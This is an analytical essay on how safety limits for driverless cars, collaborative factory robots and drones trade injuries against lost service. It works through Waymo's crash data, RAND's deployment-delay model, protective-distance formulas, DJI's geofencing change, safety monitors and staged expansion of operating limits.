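| Who drives | Injuries, easy half | Injuries, hard half | Total | System's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
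| Humans only | 200 | 200 | 400 | – |
| The system everywhere | 50 | 150 | 200 | 2 per million |
| The system on the easy half, humans on the rest | 50 | 200 | 250 | 1 per million |

The system's injury rate halves when it is restricted to the easy half, but total injuries rise by 50. An official who looked only at the company's record would think the limit had worked.

If the system caused 5 injuries per million miles on the hard half, unlimited use would lead to 300 injuries (50 + 250). With the limit, the total would still be 250, so the limit would now prevent 50 injuries. The limit is right even though this system averages 3 injuries per million miles over all 100 million miles, which is safer than human drivers. That average is a poor guide to whether the limit is worthwhile, because the limit removes only the hard miles.

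The human crash rate also has to be measured on the hard miles, since people crash more in bad conditions too. If the human average of 4 crashes per million miles comes from 2 on the easy half and 6 on the hard half, a system that causes 5 on the hard half is still safer than human drivers there. Restricting it to the easy half would then raise the total from 300 crashes to 350.

Some people would take a bus or stay at home instead of driving. Let s be the system's injury rate on the miles that a limit removes, h the human rate on the same miles, and d the share of those miles that people would otherwise drive. If the other alternatives are harmless, the limit reduces injuries when

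s > d × h

With s = 3 and h = 4, it does so if people would drive less than 75% of the lost miles. This calculation slightly favours the limit, because it leaves out bus accidents and treats a cancelled journey as no loss, even a journey to a hospital.

Stops can also do harm without a crash, for example by delaying an ambulance. In the first example, unlimited use results in 50 fewer injuries over 50 million hard miles, so stops would have to do as much harm as one extra injury per million of those miles to cancel the advantage.

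### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

A rule that keeps driverless cars off the road until they reach a certain level of safety is also a limit, and the harm from the delay can build up for decades. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model for estimating that harm, developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The model doesn't predict any of its inputs, so the user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, how quickly automated cars will spread and improve, whether automated cars will make people travel more, and whether their owners can upgrade them. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

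Kalra and Groves used the model in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) to compare allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the modelled conditions. In the long term it saved more under all of them, often by more than half a million lives.

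RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. These cars reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

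Little of the difference comes from the early cars themselves:

lives saved per year = yearly road deaths × share of miles × safety improvement

At 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and cover 10% of miles save 370 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles save about 26,600. An early start matters mainly because it brings the larger saving sooner. In the model, this happens because cars learn from the miles their owners drive. *The Enemy of Good* argues that large improvements may take a long time and be difficult to achieve before deployment. If developers could make the same progress with small fleets, the stricter policy would delay deployment by much less than 20 years. Agreement among the 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they may share a mistaken assumption.

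That assumption was reasonable in 2017, when developers had small test fleets with safety drivers. But driverless cars arrived as taxis in a few cities, instead of going on sale to the public in 2020 as in RAND's scenario. Over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. So at least one developer seems to have passed the 75% mark long before its cars were widespread, although only on the kinds of street where it chose to operate. This weakens the case for accepting cars that are only 10% safer, because much safer ones may be years away instead of decades.

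RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and says neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.

### Uncertain safety and extra car journeys

The 10% policy works only if somebody can tell that a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock estimate in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

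A rough calculation shows why small improvements are so hard to prove. At 4 injuries per million miles, human drivers would cause 4m injuries over m million miles, and chance typically moves that count up or down by √(4m). To stand out, the system's advantage should be about twice that:

10% safer: 0.4m = 2 × √(4m), so m = 100

80% safer: 3.2m = 2 × √(4m), so m ≈ 1.6

The system that is 10% safer needs 100 million miles, and the one that is 80% safer needs fewer than 2 million.

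Under the 10% policy, regulators may therefore admit a car that turns out to be worse than human drivers, but the harm is limited while the fleet is small. If automated cars covered 1% of American miles and were 10% more dangerous than people, they would add about 37 deaths a year to a total of 37,000, and regulators could withdraw them once the evidence was clear. This is a stronger argument for a gradual start than for a long wait.

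Extra travel is a bigger problem for the 10% policy. By the rule above, a car with 90% of the human injury rate reduces injuries only if more than 90% of its miles replace human driving. If a tenth of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home, the whole benefit disappears. A taxi's empty miles between customers also add travel, although human taxi drivers drive some too. Kalra and Groves's RAND model includes an input for extra travel, so its result depends on the value the user enters.

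### Waymo's injury record

Measurements from Waymo's record can replace some of the model's assumptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two of Waymo's own peer-reviewed studies of that record, both by Kusano and colleagues. In the first (2024), Waymo's driverless cars had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. It also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

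The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body, checked the record independently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while many human drivers didn't report their crashes at all. So the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

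| Source | Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer | 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| IIHS, 2026 | about 50 million | 81% fewer | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes |

The three agree on injury crashes, which is reassuring, but all rely on mileage that Waymo supplies, and their periods overlap. The results vary more by city. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but it counts a different type of crash over a longer period and compares its cars with human drivers in the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

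In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Each crash counts once, however many people were hurt and whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Newer cars are safer than old ones, which could explain part of Waymo's advantage, but the advantage was almost as large over human drivers in recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, on which Waymo collaborated, that found 90% fewer injury claims than for those drivers and 92% fewer than for drivers overall. Empty taxis could also explain part of the advantage,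 since they have fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

If needless stops caused many rear-end crashes, other drivers would probably run into Waymos unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that they ran into Waymos 40% less often than into human drivers. That reduction is much smaller than the 91% for Waymos running into others, so some stops may still cause crashes, but on city streets they don't cancel the benefit.

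### What the injury rates leave out

All of these comparisons exclude freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It also pauses its cars in some storms, while the human figures include driving in those storms, which probably makes Waymo's advantage look a little larger than it is.

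Crash rates also leave out blocked ambulances, stranded riders, and even some crashes. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which its car touched something. If a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist, the comparison doesn't include the crash.

Within those bounds, Waymo reduces injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving rather than add new travel, because it has 0.67 such crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. The company makes a weaker argument, that it would have to increase all driving by over 80% before crashes rose. That threshold is too high while its taxis replace only a little human driving. If they replaced 1% of a city's human-driven miles and increased total driving by 5%, injury crashes would rise slightly.

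The same figures give a rough estimate of the harm from a halt. Early in 2026, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. The Bay Area accounts for about 30% of its miles so far. If human drivers took over every mile, a one-day pause there would therefore cause about 0.04 extra serious-injury crashes, or one for every 27 days of pausing. A single badly delayed ambulance could outweigh that, so a short pause before a dangerous storm doesn't need to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. By the same estimate, stopping the whole service for three months would cause about 11 extra serious-injury crashes.

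This calculation isn't possible for California's freeway ban because Waymo has published no injury rate for freeways. The ban may be preventing injuries or causing them. Riders who switch to a human driver face human drivers' freeway injury rate, while those who stay with Waymo spend longer on city streets.

### Why caution now could mean more service later

The case for strict limits is strongest if a bad crash can end the whole service. When a company loses its permit, as Cruise did, its customers lose the service and human drivers take over the miles its cars would have driven. Kalra accepted this point, telling RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

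The earlier example can be extended to ten years. Without a limit, the system prevents 200 of the 400 injuries a year, and with the limit it prevents 150. If the company has a chance p of losing its permit for good at the end of each year, then

expected injuries prevented = yearly number × (1 − (1 − p)^10) / p

| Limits | Prevented per year | Yearly chance of losing the permit | Prevented over ten years |
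|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 200 | 10% | about 1,300 |
| Loose | 200 | 5% | about 1,600 |
| Strict | 150 | 1% | about 1,430 |

Strict limits do better if looser ones would raise the yearly risk above about 8%. Even at 10%, strict limits don't catch up until the eighth year, and until then more people are injured under them than under the loose limits.

A growing fleet could raise the total risk even while its cars improve. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that incidents involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million automated miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But the miles grew about 3.3 times, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. A good record also doesn't guarantee permission to operate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some council members, religious leaders, unions and rideshare drivers in Philadelphia urged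 the state to halt Waymo until it dealt with their concerns about safety and jobs.

The argument assumes that the company loses its whole service after a bad crash. If the crash happens on the hard half and a regulator closes only that half, the company goes from preventing 200 injuries a year to preventing 150, the same number it would have prevented under strict limits. Loose limits then prevent at least as many injuries as strict ones every year. California's power to restrict part of a service therefore weakens the company's reason to be cautious, provided that officials use that power and the public accepts a partial response.

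A company with strict driving limits can still lose its permit for other reasons. Cruise was suspended partly because of what it had told officials, and needless stops can also turn a city against a company. Strict limits also raise a question of fairness, because the people injured in the first seven years don't benefit from the service that their injuries help to protect. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, criticises the public attitude in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

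### The data that would decide

The most useful missing number is the system's injury rate on the miles a limit excludes. In the first example, the answer depends on whether the system's rate on the hard half of the miles is 3 or 5, compared with 4 for human drivers. By the earlier rule of thumb, it takes about 16 million miles of driving to distinguish either rate from 4. A company could collect some of this evidence with safety drivers in the cars, but the drivers would prevent some crashes, so researchers would have to estimate what the car would have done alone.

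They also need the human rate in the same conditions. Waymo says it can't adjust its comparison for the time of day, because the available mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. People crash more often late at night. A freeway comparison would also need separate human rates for roadworks, where Waymo's cars had trouble.

Researchers could find out what people do without the service by comparing ride-hailing trips, public transport use and crashes before and after a halt. This would work poorly for storm pauses, because storms change how everyone travels, but better for California's freeway ban, because its starting date had nothing to do with the weather. A survey of affected riders could show how many now drive themselves.

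Even the basic crash rate is unknown for other companies, because they have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS says only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the types of crash each group has, but that method can't show how often anyone crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow. IIHS wants a national system that collects both crashes and mileage. To cover harm outside the crash statistics, the system would also need to record how long each stopped car blocked a road and whether it delayed an emergency vehicle.

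The chance of losing a permit is harder to measure. Researchers could record how authorities respond to each serious incident and how strict the company's limits were at the time. But few companies have run large driverless services, so there is too little history to distinguish a yearly risk of 5% from one of 10%. In the ten-year example, which policy prevents more injuries depends on that difference.

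## Limits that slow, warn or adapt before they stop

Instead of stopping a machine, designers can sometimes make it slow down near people, warn its user or hand control to a simpler program. They can also start it within narrow limits and widen them as evidence comes in. Any of these can keep some of the service that a full stop would remove, though the gain is sometimes smaller than it looks.

### Slowing down near people

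A factory robot that shares its space with workers has to stop before it can hit one of them. ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for such robots, gives a formula for how far away a person must be:

protective distance = distance the person covers + distance the robot covers before it brakes + braking distance + allowances

The allowances cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, refines the calculation.

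*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to a robot arm that moves at up to 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.43 seconds to stop. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed in the specification, and the allowances are negligible.

person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) = 0.85 m

robot before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

robot while braking: 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.22 m

protective distance = 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.22 = 1.17 m

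The calculation of the protective distance uses the robot's average speed while braking, which is slightly less cautious than the specification. Nearly three quarters of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a robot that stops sooner needs much less space. If the arm stopped 0.2 seconds sooner, the protective distance would fall to about 0.74 m.

A robot that has already slowed down can also let people come closer. Svarny and colleagues calculated that a robot moving at 0.42 m/s could bump a worker's chest without exceeding the specification's pressure limit, and they chose that as the reduced speed. Their robot slowed down when a person came within 1.33 m and stopped at 0.60 m.

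Slowing also reduces output, because a robot that slows has to respond earlier than one that only stops. At 0.42 m/s, the robot loses 58% of its output. The table compares two invented workers, one who often reaches towards the robot and one who mostly walks past it.

| Minutes in each hour | Worker who reaches in | Worker who walks past |
|---|---|---|
| Spent 1.17 to 1.33 m away | 3 | 12 |
| Spent 0.60 to 1.17 m away | 9 | 3 |
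| Spent closer than 0.60 m | 2 | 2 |
| Output lost if the robot only stops | 11 | 5 |
| Output lost if it slows first | 9.0 | 10.7 |

Slowing before stopping saves two minutes an hour with the worker who reaches in, but more than doubles the time lost with the one who walks past. The table doesn't include the time the robot needs to restart after each stop. Including it would strengthen the case for slowing.

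### What robot experiments found

Svarny and colleagues had a person repeatedly reach into the robot's workspace to swap an object, and timed 20 rounds of the task under each of several rules. Rules that slowed the robot before stopping it, based on the distance between each part of the body and each part of the arm, got the task done faster than rules that only stopped it. The fastest rule slowed the robot for hands and elbows and stopped it only when the person's head came too close, because the specification doesn't allow a moving robot to touch the head. The camera and software weren't certified for safety, so a factory couldn't copy the set-up as it was.

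Another approach keeps the full stop but varies the size of the stop zone. An arm that is moving slowly, or is positioned so that it can brake quickly, needs a smaller zone than the worst case requires. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues tested this in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (2024) with 27 volunteers, who walked back and forth along a taped line into the robot's workspace.

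With a fixed zone, the robot couldn't move while a volunteer was inside its workspace. When the controller picked the shortest workable stopping time from a list and shrank the zone to match, the robot finished its task in 53.0% less time than with the fixed zone. When the controller calculated the best stopping time continuously, the robot took 60.7% less time. It could therefore do about 2.1 or 2.5 times as much work in the same period.

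Few factories would gain that much, because the volunteers kept walking in and out until the robot had finished. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a zone recalculated every 0.1 seconds made production take 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops, a loss of about 10% of output. The comparison wasn't with a fixed zone, so it doesn't show how much the moving zone saved.

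Bajrami and colleagues provide better evidence from real production, although from only two factory cells. They recorded where people walked over several shifts, then replayed those movements against different stop zones and counted the stops each zone would have caused. A large zone lets the robot work at full speed, but passers-by often trigger it. Shrinking the zone reduces these stops but may force the robot to work more slowly.

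Suppose each stop loses 20 seconds. With a large zone, the robot works at full speed but stops 20 times an hour, so it loses 400 seconds. With a medium zone, it stops 5 times and works at 95% of full speed, so it loses 280 seconds (100 for the stops and 180 for the lower speed). With a small zone, it stops once and works at 85% of full speed, so it loses 560 seconds (20 for the stop and 540 for the lower speed). The medium zone loses the least time in this example, but with fewer passers-by the large one would.

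In one of two robot cells, Bajrami and colleagues proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Output rose by 9% on average across both cells, a figure they call indicative. They used the camera only to make recommendations to the safety engineer, not to control the robot, so a camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't disable the installed protection.

Robots that slow down for people also make a production line harder to plan. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of unpredictable variation in the length of each work cycle. A manager who needs a part every 60 seconds may prefer a robot that always takes 58 seconds to one that averages 50 but sometimes takes 75.

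### Warning the pilot of a drone

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a vehicle's software treats as an operational limit. Fortune (2015) describes one that the Chinese company DJI built into its drones. The drone compares its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warns the pilot through an app when it is near one, and will not enter it. The limit depends on the accuracy of the map and the position reading. For example, a map loaded before a wildfire starts won't show the airspace that officials close because of the fire.

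Many drones also have a trigger for a lost radio link, which usually makes them fly back to the recorded take-off point and land. This works if the drone has enough battery. A drone that flies at 12 m/s needs about 4 minutes to return from 3 km away in still air. Against a wind of 8 m/s it needs 12.5 minutes, so a drone with ten minutes of battery left would come down on the way. The route home may also cross a no-fly zone, so the designer has to decide whether the geofence or the return takes priority.

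DJI removed most of its geofencing blocks on drone flights in the United States on 13 January 2025, after similar changes in the European Union the year before. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data and that its former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot gets a warning and decides whether to continue. *DJI Geofencing Shifts to FAA Data Integration* (DroneXL, 2025) notes that this gives drone operators more of the responsibility.

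DJI defended the change by calling the system an educational tool that it had introduced voluntarily in 2013, when there were few formal drone rules. It also argued that authorities can now enforce the rules themselves. Since early 2024, drones in the United States have had to broadcast an identity signal called Remote ID, which the company compared to a licence plate, according to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*.

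A block can also do harm by delaying people who have permission to fly, such as a rescue crew searching beside an airport, until somebody unlocks the drone. Suppose that each year 1,000 pilots approach a restricted zone by mistake and 50 crews approach it on authorised missions. A block stops all the pilots but also delays all the crews. A warning that turns back 95% of the pilots lets 50 into the zone but delays no crews. In that case, the warning is better only if delaying a crew does more harm, on average, than letting a drone in by mistake. DJI could help settle the question by publishing how often crews asked it to unlock a drone and how long they waited.

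Remote ID can help police find a pilot, but it doesn't keep the drone out. DJI's old system also blocked drones weighing less than 250 grams, whose pilots can switch Remote ID off, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). For these drones, the change removed the block without leaving a reliable way to identify the pilot.

In the week before the change, a drone damaged the wing of a Canadair Super Scooper that was fighting the wildfires around Los Angeles and put the aircraft out of service for a time. Engadget reported that the drone was a DJI model under 250 grams and may not have been transmitting Remote ID, so the FBI said it would have to use "investigative means" to find the pilot. The blocks were still in force, so the collision is little evidence of whether warnings work. It also doesn't prove that blocks fail, which depends on whether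 the drone's map included the airspace around the fires and whether the pilot had found a way past the block.

### Leaving a robot room to do its job

A safety monitor is a separate program that watches a machine and intervenes when the machine comes close to danger. Designers who think only about danger may produce a monitor that keeps the machine still. For example, a robot that measures the brightness of runway lights has to drive right up to them, so a rule that keeps it well away from every obstacle would make it useless.

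Engineers call a monitor permissive if it lets the machine reach the states it needs for its work. They can list those states and the hazards, then have software search for rules that prevent the hazards and keep the needed states reachable.

A wheeled robot with an arm might tip over if it drives faster than 1.5 m/s with the arm extended. The monitor can brake the wheels or lock the arm. If the designers want the robot to be able to reach every safe combination of speed and arm position, the monitor needs both interventions. It locks the arm when the robot is driving fast, and brakes the wheels to limit its speed when the arm is extended.

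But the robot may never need to drive fast. If its work requires a cruising speed of only 1 m/s, the monitor can use the brakes to keep it below 1.5 m/s at all times without ever restricting the arm. Designers who demanded that the monitor allow every safe combination would have rejected this stricter speed limit, but it interferes less with the work because the robot can keep handling boxes while the monitor brakes.

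The search can also show, before the robot is deployed, that no rule will work. Suppose the same robot has to stay out of a forbidden area and the monitor can only brake. The monitor stops the robot at the edge, then has to keep the brakes on because the robot might drive in if it released them. The robot is safe but can't move again by itself, and it could block a factory aisle. Its designers then have to either rely on a person to free it or add another intervention, such as letting it reverse.

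The method checks whether the robot can still reach a state, but not how long that takes, so a robot that waits an hour before each move could pass. If designers forget to list a task, the software can choose a rule that makes that task impossible.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can prove much more about a simple program than about one that has learned to drive from data, so runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks whether the simple one could still keep the machine safe. The simple controller takes over just before it would be too late to do so, and hands control back when the danger has passed.

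The switching point follows from what the simple controller can do. If a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 m/s, and the simple controller reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, then

switching distance = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 12 m

At 5 m/s the same calculation gives 3.5 m. A fixed limit of 12 m would be safe at both speeds but keep the slow drone from inspecting anything closer than that. The designers still have to add a margin for errors in measuring speed and distance.

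The system needs a separate threshold for handing control back. If the complex controller regained control at 12.1 m, it might fly the drone straight at the wall again and have to give up control a moment later. A designer could require the drone to be 20 m away first, or to wait several seconds. Svarny and colleagues' robot had a similar delay. It slowed or stopped at once, but sped up only after the software had confirmed that the person had left.

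The fallback can also be a remote operator. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an onboard monitor that checks whether a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles and can pass control to such an operator. In one example, a broken-down car partly blocks a motorway lane. The operator slows the vehicle while it passes the car, then restores full autonomy. The team tried the method on parcel delivery, in a laboratory and on a test track. Like all remote driving, it depends on a reliable data connection.

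A monitor can also become less useful as the main controller improves. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli found this effect in a simulated vehicle with a learned controller and a separate monitor. Further training sometimes made the controller's own driving safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

A controller that makes fewer dangerous mistakes can still crash more often if its monitor misses more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and the monitor catches 90, which leaves 10 crashes. After further training the controller makes only 40, but some of these are new kinds of mistake that the monitor can't detect. If the monitor catches only 25 of the 40, there are 15 crashes. A company that updates its driving software therefore has to test it again together with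 the monitor, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Widening a limit in stages

All these designs adjust to conditions from moment to moment. An operator can also start with a narrow limit and widen it over months, according to criteria written down beforehand. California uses a simple version of this when it requires test mileage with a safety driver and then without one. A fuller plan would also include criteria for when the operator must go back a stage.

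Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles is limited to 30 km/h and may drive at up to 50 km/h once its operator has shown that serious near misses happen less than once per 100,000 km. By the rule of thumb for crash-free miles, the fleet must drive 300,000 km without a serious near miss. A fleet whose real rate is half the permitted one has only a 22% chance of passing at the first attempt (e^−1.5), and one whose rate is a tenth of it has a 74% chance. A longer test that allows a few near misses would reject fewer fleets that meet the standard, but would take more time.

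Good results at 30 km/h are also weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform at 50 km/h, where it has 2.8 times the kinetic energy. The operator therefore needs new evidence at each stage, but collecting it faster exposes more people to the risk. A hundred vehicles that each drive 200 km a day would cover 300,000 km in 15 days, while five would need 300 days.

The condition for going back also needs a number, or the operator will be tempted to explain away each incident. At the permitted rate, the fleet should have about three near misses in 300,000 km, but it will sometimes have more by chance. The table shows how two possible triggers would perform over that distance.

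| Near misses that send the fleet back to 30 km/h | Chance of a false trip, at the permitted rate | Chance of a missed trip, at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8% | 12% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 32% |

With the trigger at eight, the operator would rarely lose the higher speed by bad luck, but a fleet three times as dangerous as allowed would stay at 50 km/h about a third of the time. The lower trigger is probably the better choice, since going back to 30 km/h loses much less service than a full stop. A single severe crash should also send the fleet back to 30 km/h, whatever the count.

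Companies may keep a limit that inspectors have already accepted, even when good evidence supports widening it. The two companies that worked with Bajrami and colleagues were reluctant to change their safety arrangements because any change meant a new risk assessment. The researchers couldn't find a third company to take part. They also cite a German survey in which 66% of respondents said safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a robot cell that was already running.

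Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the best time to set the zone is before the robot starts work. For vehicles, where much of the evidence comes only from use, a regulator could approve all the stages at the start. To move to the next stage, the operator would then have to prove it had met the condition for that stage, without reopening the whole safety case.

### The price of a flexible limit

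A machine that only runs or stops has two states to test. One with four speed settings, three weather modes and two controllers has 24 states (4 × 3 × 2) and 552 possible switches between them (24 × 23). Many of those switches may never happen, but somebody has to show which ones can't and test the rest. Faults are especially likely to matter during a switch, when one controller may act on information that the other has already discarded.

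Timing also becomes harder to prove. Functional safety standards require engineers to base the reaction times in the protective-distance formula on the software's worst-case running time, and to account for hardware faults, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. If a camera system usually finds a person in 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, engineers have to use the longer time. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the difference adds 0.72 m to the protective distance, which can cancel the benefit of a flexible zone.

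An inspector can check a fixed stop zone with a tape measure, and workers can see it if the factory paints a line on the floor. When the zone changes ten times a second, workers have to trust the software, and the inspector needs the robot's records of speed and position to find out whether it stopped in time. Similarly, anyone can see whether driverless taxis are running in a storm, but hardly anyone on the pavement can tell whether a passing taxi has slowed down as much as its rain setting requires.

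Engineers can keep some of that simplicity by using fewer steps than the software could handle. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the robot's speed rises linearly from zero at an inner boundary to full speed at an outer one. More elaborate rules were possible, but a safety assessor can understand this one during acceptance testing. A regulator can also set a fixed maximum for a flexible limit. If a taxi may choose its own speed in rain but never exceed 40 km/h, a police officer with a speed gun can still check the maximum, which is the most important part of the rule.
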